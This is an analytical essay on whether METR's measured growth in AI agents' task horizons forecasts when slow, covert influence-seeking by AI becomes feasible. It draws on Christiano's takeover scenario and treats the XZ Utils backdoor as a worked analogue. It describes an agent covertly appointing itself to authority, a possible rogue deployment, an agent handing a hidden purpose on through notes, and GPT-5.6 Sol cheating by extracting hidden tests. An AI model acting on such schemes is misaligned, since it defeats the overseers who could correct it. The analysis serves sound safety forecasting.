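# What growth in AI agents' task horizons shows about when slow, covert influence-seeking becomes feasible

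## Slow influence-seeking and the argument from task length

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It acts, receives the result and acts again, so it can complete work without a person directing each step. The length of the tasks agents can complete, measured by the working time a skilled person would need for the same job, has been doubling every few months. AI safety researchers have worried for years that an AI system could covertly gain influence over months or years, until nobody is in a position to take it back. This looks like a very long task. If it is one, the growth in task length appears to give a rough date for when an agent could do it. That inference has several parts, and each can fail independently of the others.

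### Influence first, the turn later

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), gave a well-known description of the danger in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He doubted the stereotyped catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. The first half of the essay describes a society that gets better and better at pursuing what it can measure, such as lower reported crime rather than lower actual crime. The second half is about influence-seeking.

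The argument starts from the observation that organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth all tend to expand their own influence. Anything with that tendency can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds it back. Developers could accidentally train an AI model that has the same tendency. Training searches through a vast number of policies (ways of choosing what to do in each situation) and keeps those that score well on whatever the developers measure. A policy that aims at influence would also score well, because good performance leads people to deploy a system, trust it and give it more to do. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish a helpful policy from one that performs well now in order to gain influence later.

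Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such policies. One reason for concern is that influence would be useful for a great many goals, whereas the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. One reason for reassurance is that training changes a model gradually, and it may settle on roughly the right behaviour while the model is still too unsophisticated to benefit from influence-seeking. He gave this reassurance limited weight because, once a model is sophisticated enough but still understands the goal imperfectly, a small change towards influence-seeking raises its score just as well as a small change towards understanding the goal better. Overall, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent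 it.

The order of events makes this a slow danger. Early on, influence-seeking systems gain ground mostly by being useful and looking harmless. They sell services people want, or give policy advice sensible enough that people consult them more widely. Some failures happen along the way. Christiano imagines an automated company that takes the money and disappears, and an automated law enforcement system that starts seizing resources when someone tries to shut it down. But if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, alarming enough to justify an expensive response. Eventually society depends on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. The systems then gain more from controlling what is left after a catastrophe than from continuing to behave well, and a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could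 set off a cascade of failures. In a quieter ending, military leaders one day issue an order and no person or machine obeys it.

"Influence" covers more than the power to persuade. A Vox article about the essay took it to mean persuasive power, and a reader objected in a comment under the essay that the word means power and numbers in general, including military force.

The essay gives no date and no estimate of how hard any of this would be for an AI system. It also doesn't assume a single agent with a plan, since Christiano thought the concern would hold whether the reasoning happens in one computer or across a whole economy of interacting agents. An argument from task length has to be narrower, because it concerns an agent that pursues influence as a task it can carry out well or badly from beginning to end.

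*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a related danger in which machines replace people in the economy, culture and government, and those institutions then have less and less reason to serve people. This can happen without any AI seeking power, hiding its aims or turning against anyone, so it does not depend on whether an agent can keep a secret or pursue a goal over a long period.

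### Could an agent do it, and would it try?

Influence-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps resources, access, trust or authority beyond what the assigned task needs. *Slow* influence-seeking stretches over months or years and stays hidden from those who could stop it. In an invented example from *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for covert misbehaviour by agents, an agent proposes a change to the file that sets out who has authority over a system. The change creates a "Security Officer" who must approve every later change, and the agent then gives itself the job. It can defend the move as better security, but its long-term goal is to become indispensable.

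An agent can meet the definition without craving power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates this with an experiment in which agents played hide-and-seek. They earned points only for hiding or for finding each other, yet the hiders learned to lock movable blocks in place as barriers and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. The agents learned to control these objects because doing so helped them win.

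An agent's *trajectory* is the whole sequence of its actions and observations in one run. Later actions in a trajectory depend on how earlier ones turned out. *A Security Analysis of Long-Horizon Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an agent that guards a computer network. It collects logs, raises alerts, recommends countermeasures and adjusts its next decisions to what it has already seen. A mistake at one stage, or a falsehood that an attacker has planted, can affect what the agent does later. A year-long scheme would probably span a great many trajectories, and its aim would somehow have to survive from each to the next.

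*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, uses the *time horizon* to describe how long a task an agent can manage. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the working time a skilled person would need.

A time horizon is evidence about whether an agent could do something (feasibility). Whether it would try (propensity) needs other evidence, and safety assessments already treat the two separately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed their means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded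 that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they did not have the means to make one highly robust.

Motive is the same as propensity. Means and opportunity are both part of feasibility, because even a skilled agent fails if the safeguards catch it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly makes two claims that can be doubted separately: that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment of which the company is unaware is very unlikely.

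### The argument in seven premises

Philosophers have given the wider case for worrying about power-seeking AI an explicit form. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) splits it into named premises, among them that it will become possible and affordable to build powerful agentic systems, and that some misaligned systems of this kind will seek power over humans. The argument from task length gains from the same treatment. In full it runs:

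1. Slow influence-seeking is a long task: a skilled person would need months or years of work to do it.
2. Evaluators can measure task length, and a task that takes people longer is harder for agents.
3. The measured length that agents manage keeps growing until it reaches months or years.
4. Success stays likely over the whole length of such a task.
5. Skill carries over from software to people and institutions.
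6. An agent can hold a course for months.
7. The agent stays undetected by those who could stop it.

If all seven hold, an agent could gain influence slowly and covertly starting around the *crossing date*, when the extrapolated time horizon reaches the length of the task.

Growth in time horizons helps predict when slow influence-seeking becomes feasible only if such influence-seeking is a long task. This premise is not obvious. METR counts a task as long only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Influence might also accumulate through many short, independent tasks. That would not necessarily reduce the danger, since an agent that needs no long plan could gain influence before time horizons reach the length the argument assumes is necessary.

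Three durations are easy to confuse here. Human task length is how long a task takes a person, and it serves as a measure of difficulty. Running time is how long the agent itself works, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Calendar time is how long an undertaking lasts in the world, including waiting. Slow influence-seeking is slow in calendar time by definition, but that doesn't determine how much work it involves. A club member might take three years to become its trusted treasurer and spend only a few days of that on anything aimed at the post. It is therefore a mistake to put "three years" into the argument's first premise as the task length just because the scheme lasts three years.

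The argument uses growth in task horizons to convert a task length into a date. That growth is continuing for now. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast improvement in November 2026, and add that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. But the premise also requires the trend to continue well past the task lengths that anyone has tested.

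A task, a unit and a trend are enough to calculate a crossing date, and informal versions of the argument tend to stop there. Whether anything happens on that date depends on the remaining four premises.

A 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time. In a blog post about the original time-horizon paper, *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, an engineer asked what the time horizon for "world domination" might be, and noted that the models would not need a 50% success rate because one success would be enough. That is right if failed attempts don't make later ones harder. But a failed attempt at covert influence may well do so, because it can alert people to the next one. The success rate an agent needs therefore depends on how visible its failures are, and the higher that rate is, the later agents' time horizons will become long enough.

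The argument needs the transfer premise because METR measured time horizons on tasks unlike influence-seeking. Those tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and were chosen to be self-contained and scorable by computer. Gaining influence means dealing with people who have their own purposes, inside institutions where no program checks whether a conversation went well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes models as still weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding.

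Within one trajectory, keeping to a goal is largely part of succeeding at a long task. But an agent in a test has written instructions that state the goal. An agent with a covert aim has no instructions stating that aim, so it has to preserve the aim itself through interruptions, new assignments and perhaps its own replacement by a newer model.

Finally, time horizons don't measure whether an agent can evade people who are trying to find and stop it. Christiano calls efforts to stop influence-seekers "immune systems" and argues that they work only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge over the influence-seeker. They can also backfire, because if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to seek influence. Moving slowly makes a scheme look innocuous, but it also gives people more time to notice it.

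The seven premises are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities together would be a mistake. An agent that recovers well from its own errors will probably also be better at sticking to a plan, and one that understands people well enough to win their trust may also understand what makes them suspicious. The same progress could make several premises true at about the same time.

Even then, the conclusion concerns only what an agent *could* do. Predicting what it *would* do requires a further premise about propensity. That premise usually rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for so many purposes that agents with very different goals would seek it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives this idea qualified support. In many situations no notion of power ranks the agent's options, so instrumental convergence does not help predict which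 one the agent will take. It is more predictive when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. Slow influence-seeking, however, consists mostly of small gains that leave the agent far from such power. An agent would have to foresee where those gains lead and care about the outcome. Growth in task length would bear on this directly only if the training that enables agents to finish longer tasks also gives them longer-term aims.

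## What kind of task slow influence-seeking is

Whether slow influence-seeking is a long task depends on whether "long" refers to elapsed time or to the amount of work, and on whether one agent has to do all the work. A scheme can last for years but take only a few weeks of work, or it can take years of work made up entirely of short pieces.

### Human task length, running time and calendar time

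Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take humans, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may need only one hour to do a five-hour task. A METR (2026) note by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors lists this first among the method's limitations. A time horizon is the amount of *serial* human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, and it doesn't measure how long the agent can work independently. Serial labour is work whose steps have to follow one another, so ten people can't finish it in a tenth of the time.

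Hours may seem an odd measure of difficulty. In *47*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) put it to METR's David Rein that anyone able to solve a simple differential equation may do it about as quickly as another person multiplies two numbers by hand, yet the equation seems harder. Rein answered that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models can already solve Olympiad problems that very few people can, but they still fail at errands not much harder than booking a flight. With expertise set aside, difficulty is something like the number of actions a task requires, though he called that notion "mushy". This measure suits slow influence-seeking fairly well, because winning people's trust takes many steps that have to fit together and rarely requires exotic knowledge.

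METR's evaluations show how far running time and calendar time can differ. An evaluation involves about a thousand runs, which in theory could all finish in roughly a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious results. Faster agents would shorten the runs but do little to reduce those one to two weeks.

### The XZ Utils backdoor, 2021 to 2024

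The XZ Utils backdoor is a human case in which the three lengths diverged over years. XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools found in most Linux systems. For a long time one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it, deciding which changes went in and publishing each new version. A contributor using the name Jia Tan earned a share of that authority and used it to secretly add a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on other people's computers without logging in.

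*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Russ Cox, 2024) dates the first contact to 29 October 2021, when Tan sent the project's mailing list a small, harmless patch (a proposed change). More patches followed, and Collin merged the first change under Tan's email address on 7 February 2022. Between April and June, two other correspondents, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained about the slow pace. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby, and Ens cited this as a reason for him to hand the project over. By 29 June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities created to push Collin to give Tan more control.

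By 30 December 2022 Tan could make changes to the project directly. On 18 March 2023 Tan published a new version for the first time, and two days later arranged for Google's automated bug-finding service to send its reports to Tan. In June an otherwise unknown "Hans Jansen" contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to a page Tan controlled.

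Tan added the hidden code on 23 February 2024 and released it the next day. On 28 March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer investigating unusually slow remote logins, found the backdoor, and he warned the public on the 29th. Przymus and Durieux (2025) studied the project's records in *Wolves in the Repository*. They report that the compromised release never got beyond test versions of the affected systems and that, as far as they know, nobody ever used the backdoor.

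The affair took 29 months. Tan spent 14 months getting direct access and another 14 working as a maintainer before abusing that access. The abuse was discovered within five weeks.

### How many hours it took

Nobody outside the operation knows how much work it took, but the public record allows a rough estimate. The natural unit is the commit, a single recorded change to the code. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) attributes 17.4% of the project's 2,854 main-branch commits to Tan, or about 500. *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) counts 690 across all branches, the parallel versions of the code that developers keep, probably counting some changes more than once.

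Przymus and Durieux sorted the changed lines by type and found that most of Tan's contributions were documentation and translation. Tan also seems to have used grammar checkers and translation software to produce them. An average of half an hour to two hours per commit seems reasonable, but it is a guess. The estimate below adds 50% to the commit time for reviewing other people's code, announcing releases and answering users' questions. There is almost no evidence of how long it took to build the backdoor and run the false correspondents, so the estimate uses a wide range for that work.

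| Work | Assumption | Low (hours) | High (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 500 at half an hour; 690 at two hours | 250 | 1,380 |
| Reviews, releases, correspondence | Half as much again | 125 | 690 |
| Backdoor and false correspondents | Guess | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 575 | 3,070 |

The timing of Tan's commits provides one independent check on the upper figure. Bachmeyer (2024), in a reply to *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, found that about 85% of the commits fell within the same five hours of the day. A person who worked those five hours every weekday for the full 126 weeks would have worked 3,150 hours. Bachmeyer called the analysis a work in progress, and a commit's timestamp shows only when someone recorded the work. Still, a total far above 3,000 hours would require either a second worker or a lot of activity that left no trace.

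So the operation took roughly 600 to 3,000 hours. At METR's rate of 167 hours per month of work, that is about 3.5 to 18 months of full-time work, spread over 29 calendar months. An agent working five times as fast as a person would need 5 to 25 days of continuous running. (Five is an illustration; METR gives no exact figure.) Using 29 months as the human task length would overstate it by a factor of about 1.6 to 8, or up to three doublings of the time horizon.

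Tan spent most of the remaining time waiting for other people. Collin was slow to reply, and told the mailing list that things happen in small steps. Przymus and Durieux note that the malicious version came out shortly before new releases of two major Linux systems, and an attacker can't bring those releases forward. Working faster would have helped Tan very little, and a newcomer who sent 500 patches in two weeks would have looked strange.

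### Splitting the operation into short acts

The estimate adds up everything Tan did, but a time horizon concerns serial labour, and a large total can consist of many short, largely unrelated tasks. Under METR's rule about divisible work, a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a long task, and neither does searching ten million words of text for a few hidden facts, because many people or copies of a model could share the work. METR's example of a task that is truly long is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

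Much of Tan's work looks more like the maths problems. Correcting a translation in March doesn't require remembering a compiler warning fixed in January. Przymus and Durieux count only eight malicious commits, and the rest were mostly ordinary maintenance. Collin also came to trust a name, so a different worker could have used it every day and still built up the same trust, provided that the patches were good and the tone of the emails stayed roughly constant.

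Several people may have shared some of the work. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, notes that Tan committed the malicious code at hours quite unlike the account's usual ones. A team could explain this, but so could an individual in a rush. The supporting roles were small either way. Kumar sent six short messages in the pressure campaign, and Jansen made one contribution in 2023 and did some lobbying in 2024. An agent with a one-hour time horizon could write messages like those.

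It is also possible that nobody planned the 29 months. One hypothesis that Securelist leaves open is that Tan was a genuine contributor whom a small team manipulated in early 2024, and that Kumar's and Ens's complaints two years earlier were a coincidence. The hostile part of the operation would then have lasted a few weeks. This seems unlikely, because Kumar, besides wanting somebody new, at one point asked why Tan couldn't commit a patch personally. Cox also notes that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. But something similar could easily happen with AI agents. An agent could do honest work for a year, acquire broad access because the work was good, and only then find a reason to misuse it. This would look like a patient scheme even if the agent had schemed for only an afternoon.

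In Christiano's account of influence-seeking, selection can spread the behaviour even if no agent has a plan. If a company runs many slightly different agents and keeps copying the ones its staff rely on most, agents that happen to make themselves hard to replace would multiply. Their influence would grow from year to year even if none of them did a task longer than an hour.

### Why one thread might still matter

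Useful acts don't produce a backdoor by themselves, and thousands of people send patches to open-source projects without ever controlling one. Tan differed in which tasks to take on. Przymus and Durieux describe how Tan set up the project's new home on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and used the move to replace Collin's email address with Tan's own in the form for reporting problems. The change was trivial housekeeping on its own, but it was worth making for someone who expected to need early warning of complaints a year later. A worker who didn't know the purpose would have had no reason to choose that task over many others.

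The steps also had to happen in order, because each depended on the one before. Tan could not publish a poisoned version without the right to publish, could not get that right without Collin's confidence, and could not win his confidence without a record of decent work. More workers would have produced more patches, but they could not have started the last step before finishing the first.

The strongest evidence for a single thread comes from the two weeks after the release, when several things went wrong. On 29 February 2024 a developer with no connection to the plot proposed a change to another program that would have cut the backdoor off from its target. On 4 March testers of Red Hat's Linux systems began seeing errors that pointed to the hidden code. The proposed change went through on 5 March. Tan had to silence the errors before anyone traced them, and get a working version into wide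 use before the change took effect there. Tan published a fake repair on 8 March as a distraction, then on 9 March published the real repair under a false explanation and put out a second compromised release. This part of Cox's timeline closely resembles METR's debugging example. Each problem made sense only to someone who knew what the hidden code did, what the testers had seen and what Tan had already told them.

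Even when each step depends on earlier ones, a long operation doesn't always require any one agent to do a long task, because agents can leave notes. An agent could read a page of instructions, do one job, update the page and stop, and a fresh agent could carry on the next day. Whether this works depends on how much the next agent needs to know about what came before. For the first two years of the XZ operation, a page might have been enough, telling each agent to keep the patches small and sound, be patient with Collin, and take on any duty he seemed tired of. For the fortnight in March 2024, the notes would have had to be very long. Notes also carry a risk that an honest project doesn't face, because other people can find a written account of a hidden purpose. Leaving the purpose out makes the notes safer to keep but less useful to the next agent.

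The XZ case therefore seems to have combined two kinds of work. Gaining authority was slow, serial work that one worker could easily hand over to the next. Exploiting that authority was quick but required close knowledge of everything that had come before. Only the exploitation clearly resembles the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons.

### Where a time horizon helps with the forecast

A time horizon applies most directly to a scheme that one agent has to carry out because later steps depend on the details of earlier ones. The relevant length is then the serial working time, which for something on the scale of XZ would be at most the 600 to 3,000 hours estimated above. Even for such a scheme, the horizon is only a loose guide, because METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most work that takes people months needs collaboration. The note by the time-horizon author calls speculation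 about months-long or years-long horizons "fraught" partly for this reason. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project given normal feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job with no help at all. There is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve a back-and-forth with a human. This ambiguity matters for a scheme like XZ because Tan's operation relied on dealing with other people throughout.

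If the scheme can run on notes, the time horizon an agent needs depends on the longest single piece of work rather than the total. Even without the backdoor, Tan had influence in the full sense once he became a maintainer, and the table puts the work of getting there at 375 to 2,070 hours. If the longest indivisible piece of that work, perhaps a difficult patch or a release, took 40 hours, an agent would need a time horizon 9 to 52 times shorter than the total suggests. At one doubling every six months, close to METR's long-run figure of six to seven, the crossing date would come between a year and a half and almost three years sooner. Uncertainty about how to divide the work therefore affects the forecast at least as much as uncertainty about how many hours it took.

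An agent that a company has put to work on its own code may need even less. It starts with some of the access that Tan took fourteen months to earn, and it builds further trust by doing its job. A scheme might add little to that job beyond an occasional choice about which duty to volunteer for. The hard part is remembering the purpose of those choices over months of unrelated assignments.

For opportunistic influence-seeking, a time horizon can help estimate only when agents could carry out the final misuse, because the long period of honest service before it isn't part of a scheme. That misuse might take a human hours or days, so it may already be within agents' reach. When influence grows through selection, without any agent pursuing it as a task, there is no task length to compare with a time horizon. The speed of that growth depends on how widely people deploy agents, what they reward,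 and how readily they hand over decisions.

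## How task horizons are measured and where they stand

We can use an estimate of the hours of skilled work that went into an operation like the XZ backdoor to forecast when AI agents could carry out a similar one, but only if we also measure agents' abilities in hours of skilled work.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed such a measure in his 2023 essay *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t* for each one. A one-month AGI, for example, would do most projects better than most experts given a month for each. Testing this properly would require a representative sample of all human cognitive tasks. METR's time horizon also uses expert time as its scale, but it covers a far narrower range of work, and an agent only has to succeed at a task, not outperform experts.

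### Timing people and running agents

METR begins by choosing a set of tasks. The set it used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions. Looking up a fact online takes a person a few minutes. According to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a specialist needs about eight hours for one of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics processor.

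METR then pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

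METR times people who have never seen the task before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. METR thinks someone who already knew the project would be quicker. Jia Tan had worked on XZ for two years by the time of the backdoor, so an hour of Tan's work may correspond to several hours on METR's scale. An agent with a 40-hour time horizon might manage only work that would take an established maintainer 10 or 20 hours.

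Next, METR runs the agent through a *scaffold*, the software that connects the language model to its tools. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, with limits on time and the amount of text it can process, and each attempt either passes or fails. Programs and human reviewers then look for passes the agent got by cheating.

The scaffold and the infrastructure seem to matter less than the tasks. When METR moved from its own evaluation software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon on the same tasks fell from 289 minutes to 270. The horizon of GPT-4o, a much weaker model, fell by about a third, but only from nine minutes to six.

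### Turning passes and failures into a time horizon

METR now has a human time and a success rate for each task, and fits a curve through them. If *t* is the human task length and *S(t)* is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit finds the two numbers *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

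This is logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. METR groups tasks that are near-copies of each other into families and reduces their weight, so that a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Suppose an agent has *h* = 8 hours and *β* = 2/3. The formula then gives these chances:

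| Human task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which here is one hour. With a steeper slope of *β* = 2, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of four hours and the same 50% horizon of eight. Real curves can be at least as shallow as the one in the table. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one. The 80% horizon is the better guide for a scheme whose failures would attract attention.

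The last row of the table is a guess, because no task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes people longer than 30 hours. The formula gives a chance of success for a task of any length, including a year, even if no agent has been tested on one that long.

A 50% success rate could mean either that an agent succeeds on half its attempts at each task, or that it always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half. METR's results fall between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This weakens the suggestion that an agent seeking influence needs only one success in many attempts, because retrying helps with tasks where its results are mixed but not with tasks it always fails.

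### Whether longer tasks are harder

The argument from task length depends on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. Nguyen and Fithian tested this. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time lowers an agent's odds of success by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI systems in the data, that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. They required only that difficulty never fall as human time increases.

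Their curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new curve also predicted results held out of the fit better than METR's line did.

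Overall, human time was a good guide to difficulty on these tasks, so the premise holds for them. But the early growth may look more impressive than it was. The horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and much of that increase fell within the flat stretch. Later gains did not benefit from it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and point out that the fit doesn't use release dates. The trend appears only in a plot of the fitted horizons against those dates.

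### The readings up to January 2026

In March 2025, METR published its first data, which covered models released since 2019, and found that the frontier time horizon was doubling about every seven months. METR later put the figure at 196 days, or about six and a half months.

In January 2026, METR replaced the original set of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the horizons measured on both sets. Every row except the last predates a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

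| Agent | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
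| Claude Opus 4.6 | not measured | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the original tasks to 131 days on the new ones. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The AI systems had hardly changed, but on the new tasks the older models scored lower and most of the newer ones scored higher, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The choice of tasks alone can therefore change the measured doubling time by about a fifth.

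The change also explains why Newsroom America gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, when METR reported seven months in March 2025. Four months is close to the 131-day doubling time on the new tasks.

### Readings near the end of the task set

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first agent to come close to the limit of what Time Horizon 1.1 could measure. Aigazine reported METR's initial estimate of 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March METR found that its fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow and the 50% time horizons of strong models too long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives the corrected estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

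Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low. But she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the task set has few very long tasks, and for many of those the time a human would need is a guess.

The interval is wide because few of the tasks were longer than Opus 4.6's 50% point, the task length at which its success rate drops to one half. The fit needs a good number of failures on tasks longer than that point to locate it. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts, with repeats allowed, and fitting the curve again each time. When a sample leaves out the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the estimated 50% point becomes much longer.

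A METR (2026) note on modelling assumptions examines how much horizon estimates depend on choices that could reasonably have been different. One exercise edits Opus 4.6's results so that the model passes every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edited results are strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours. METR's curve leaves almost no room for failure on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

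The author also recalculated the horizons without the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the set. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of machine-learning problems on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and the author thinks the scores are probably legitimate, but the 12-hour estimate still depends heavily on a few tasks.

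On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February had already described the task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents passed almost everything in it. In May the chart also had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR cautions against treating it as a complete record of the most capable models.

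### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

A month and a half later, cheating made a task-horizon estimate nearly meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests in one case, and extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer in another.

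METR normally counts cheating as failure, and scored that way, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheats as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. When it discarded them, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left, and the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

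None of the three scoring rules measures whether the agent could have done the task honestly. Counting a cheat as a failure may overlook a task the agent could have completed properly, while counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. The 270-hour estimate is probably more misleading than the low one, because METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The low estimate may still be too low, and nobody can tell by how much without getting the model to attempt those tasks honestly.

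An agent that exploits a fault in its test has also shown some ability to get around controls, which an influence-seeker would need. But a time horizon measures that ability poorly, because finding the fault may take an hour, while the 270-hour figure counts the full length of the task the agent avoided.

### Tasks that take people weeks

Some agents can do much longer tasks than the spring readings suggest. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, agents must recreate complex programs in a different programming language from the original, without seeing the source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that agents could complete such tasks even when the work would take people weeks.

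Two working weeks come to about 80 hours, nearly seven times Opus 4.6's measured time horizon. One reason for the gap may be that MirrorCode has an unusually clear goal. An agent can check whether the rebuilt program behaves like the original, so it can find errors one at a time and confirm when it has finished. METR saw the same pattern in software projects at AI companies. Agents completed work that would take experts days or weeks on tasks where progress was easy to verify, such as looking for security flaws or making programs faster. They did significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

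An agent's time horizon therefore varies across software tasks. It can be weeks on tasks where the agent can check every step, and hours on a more mixed set. For a scheme like XZ, this suggests that agents may be able to write and test hidden code well before they can deal with a wary maintainer, whose replies don't clearly show whether a step has worked.

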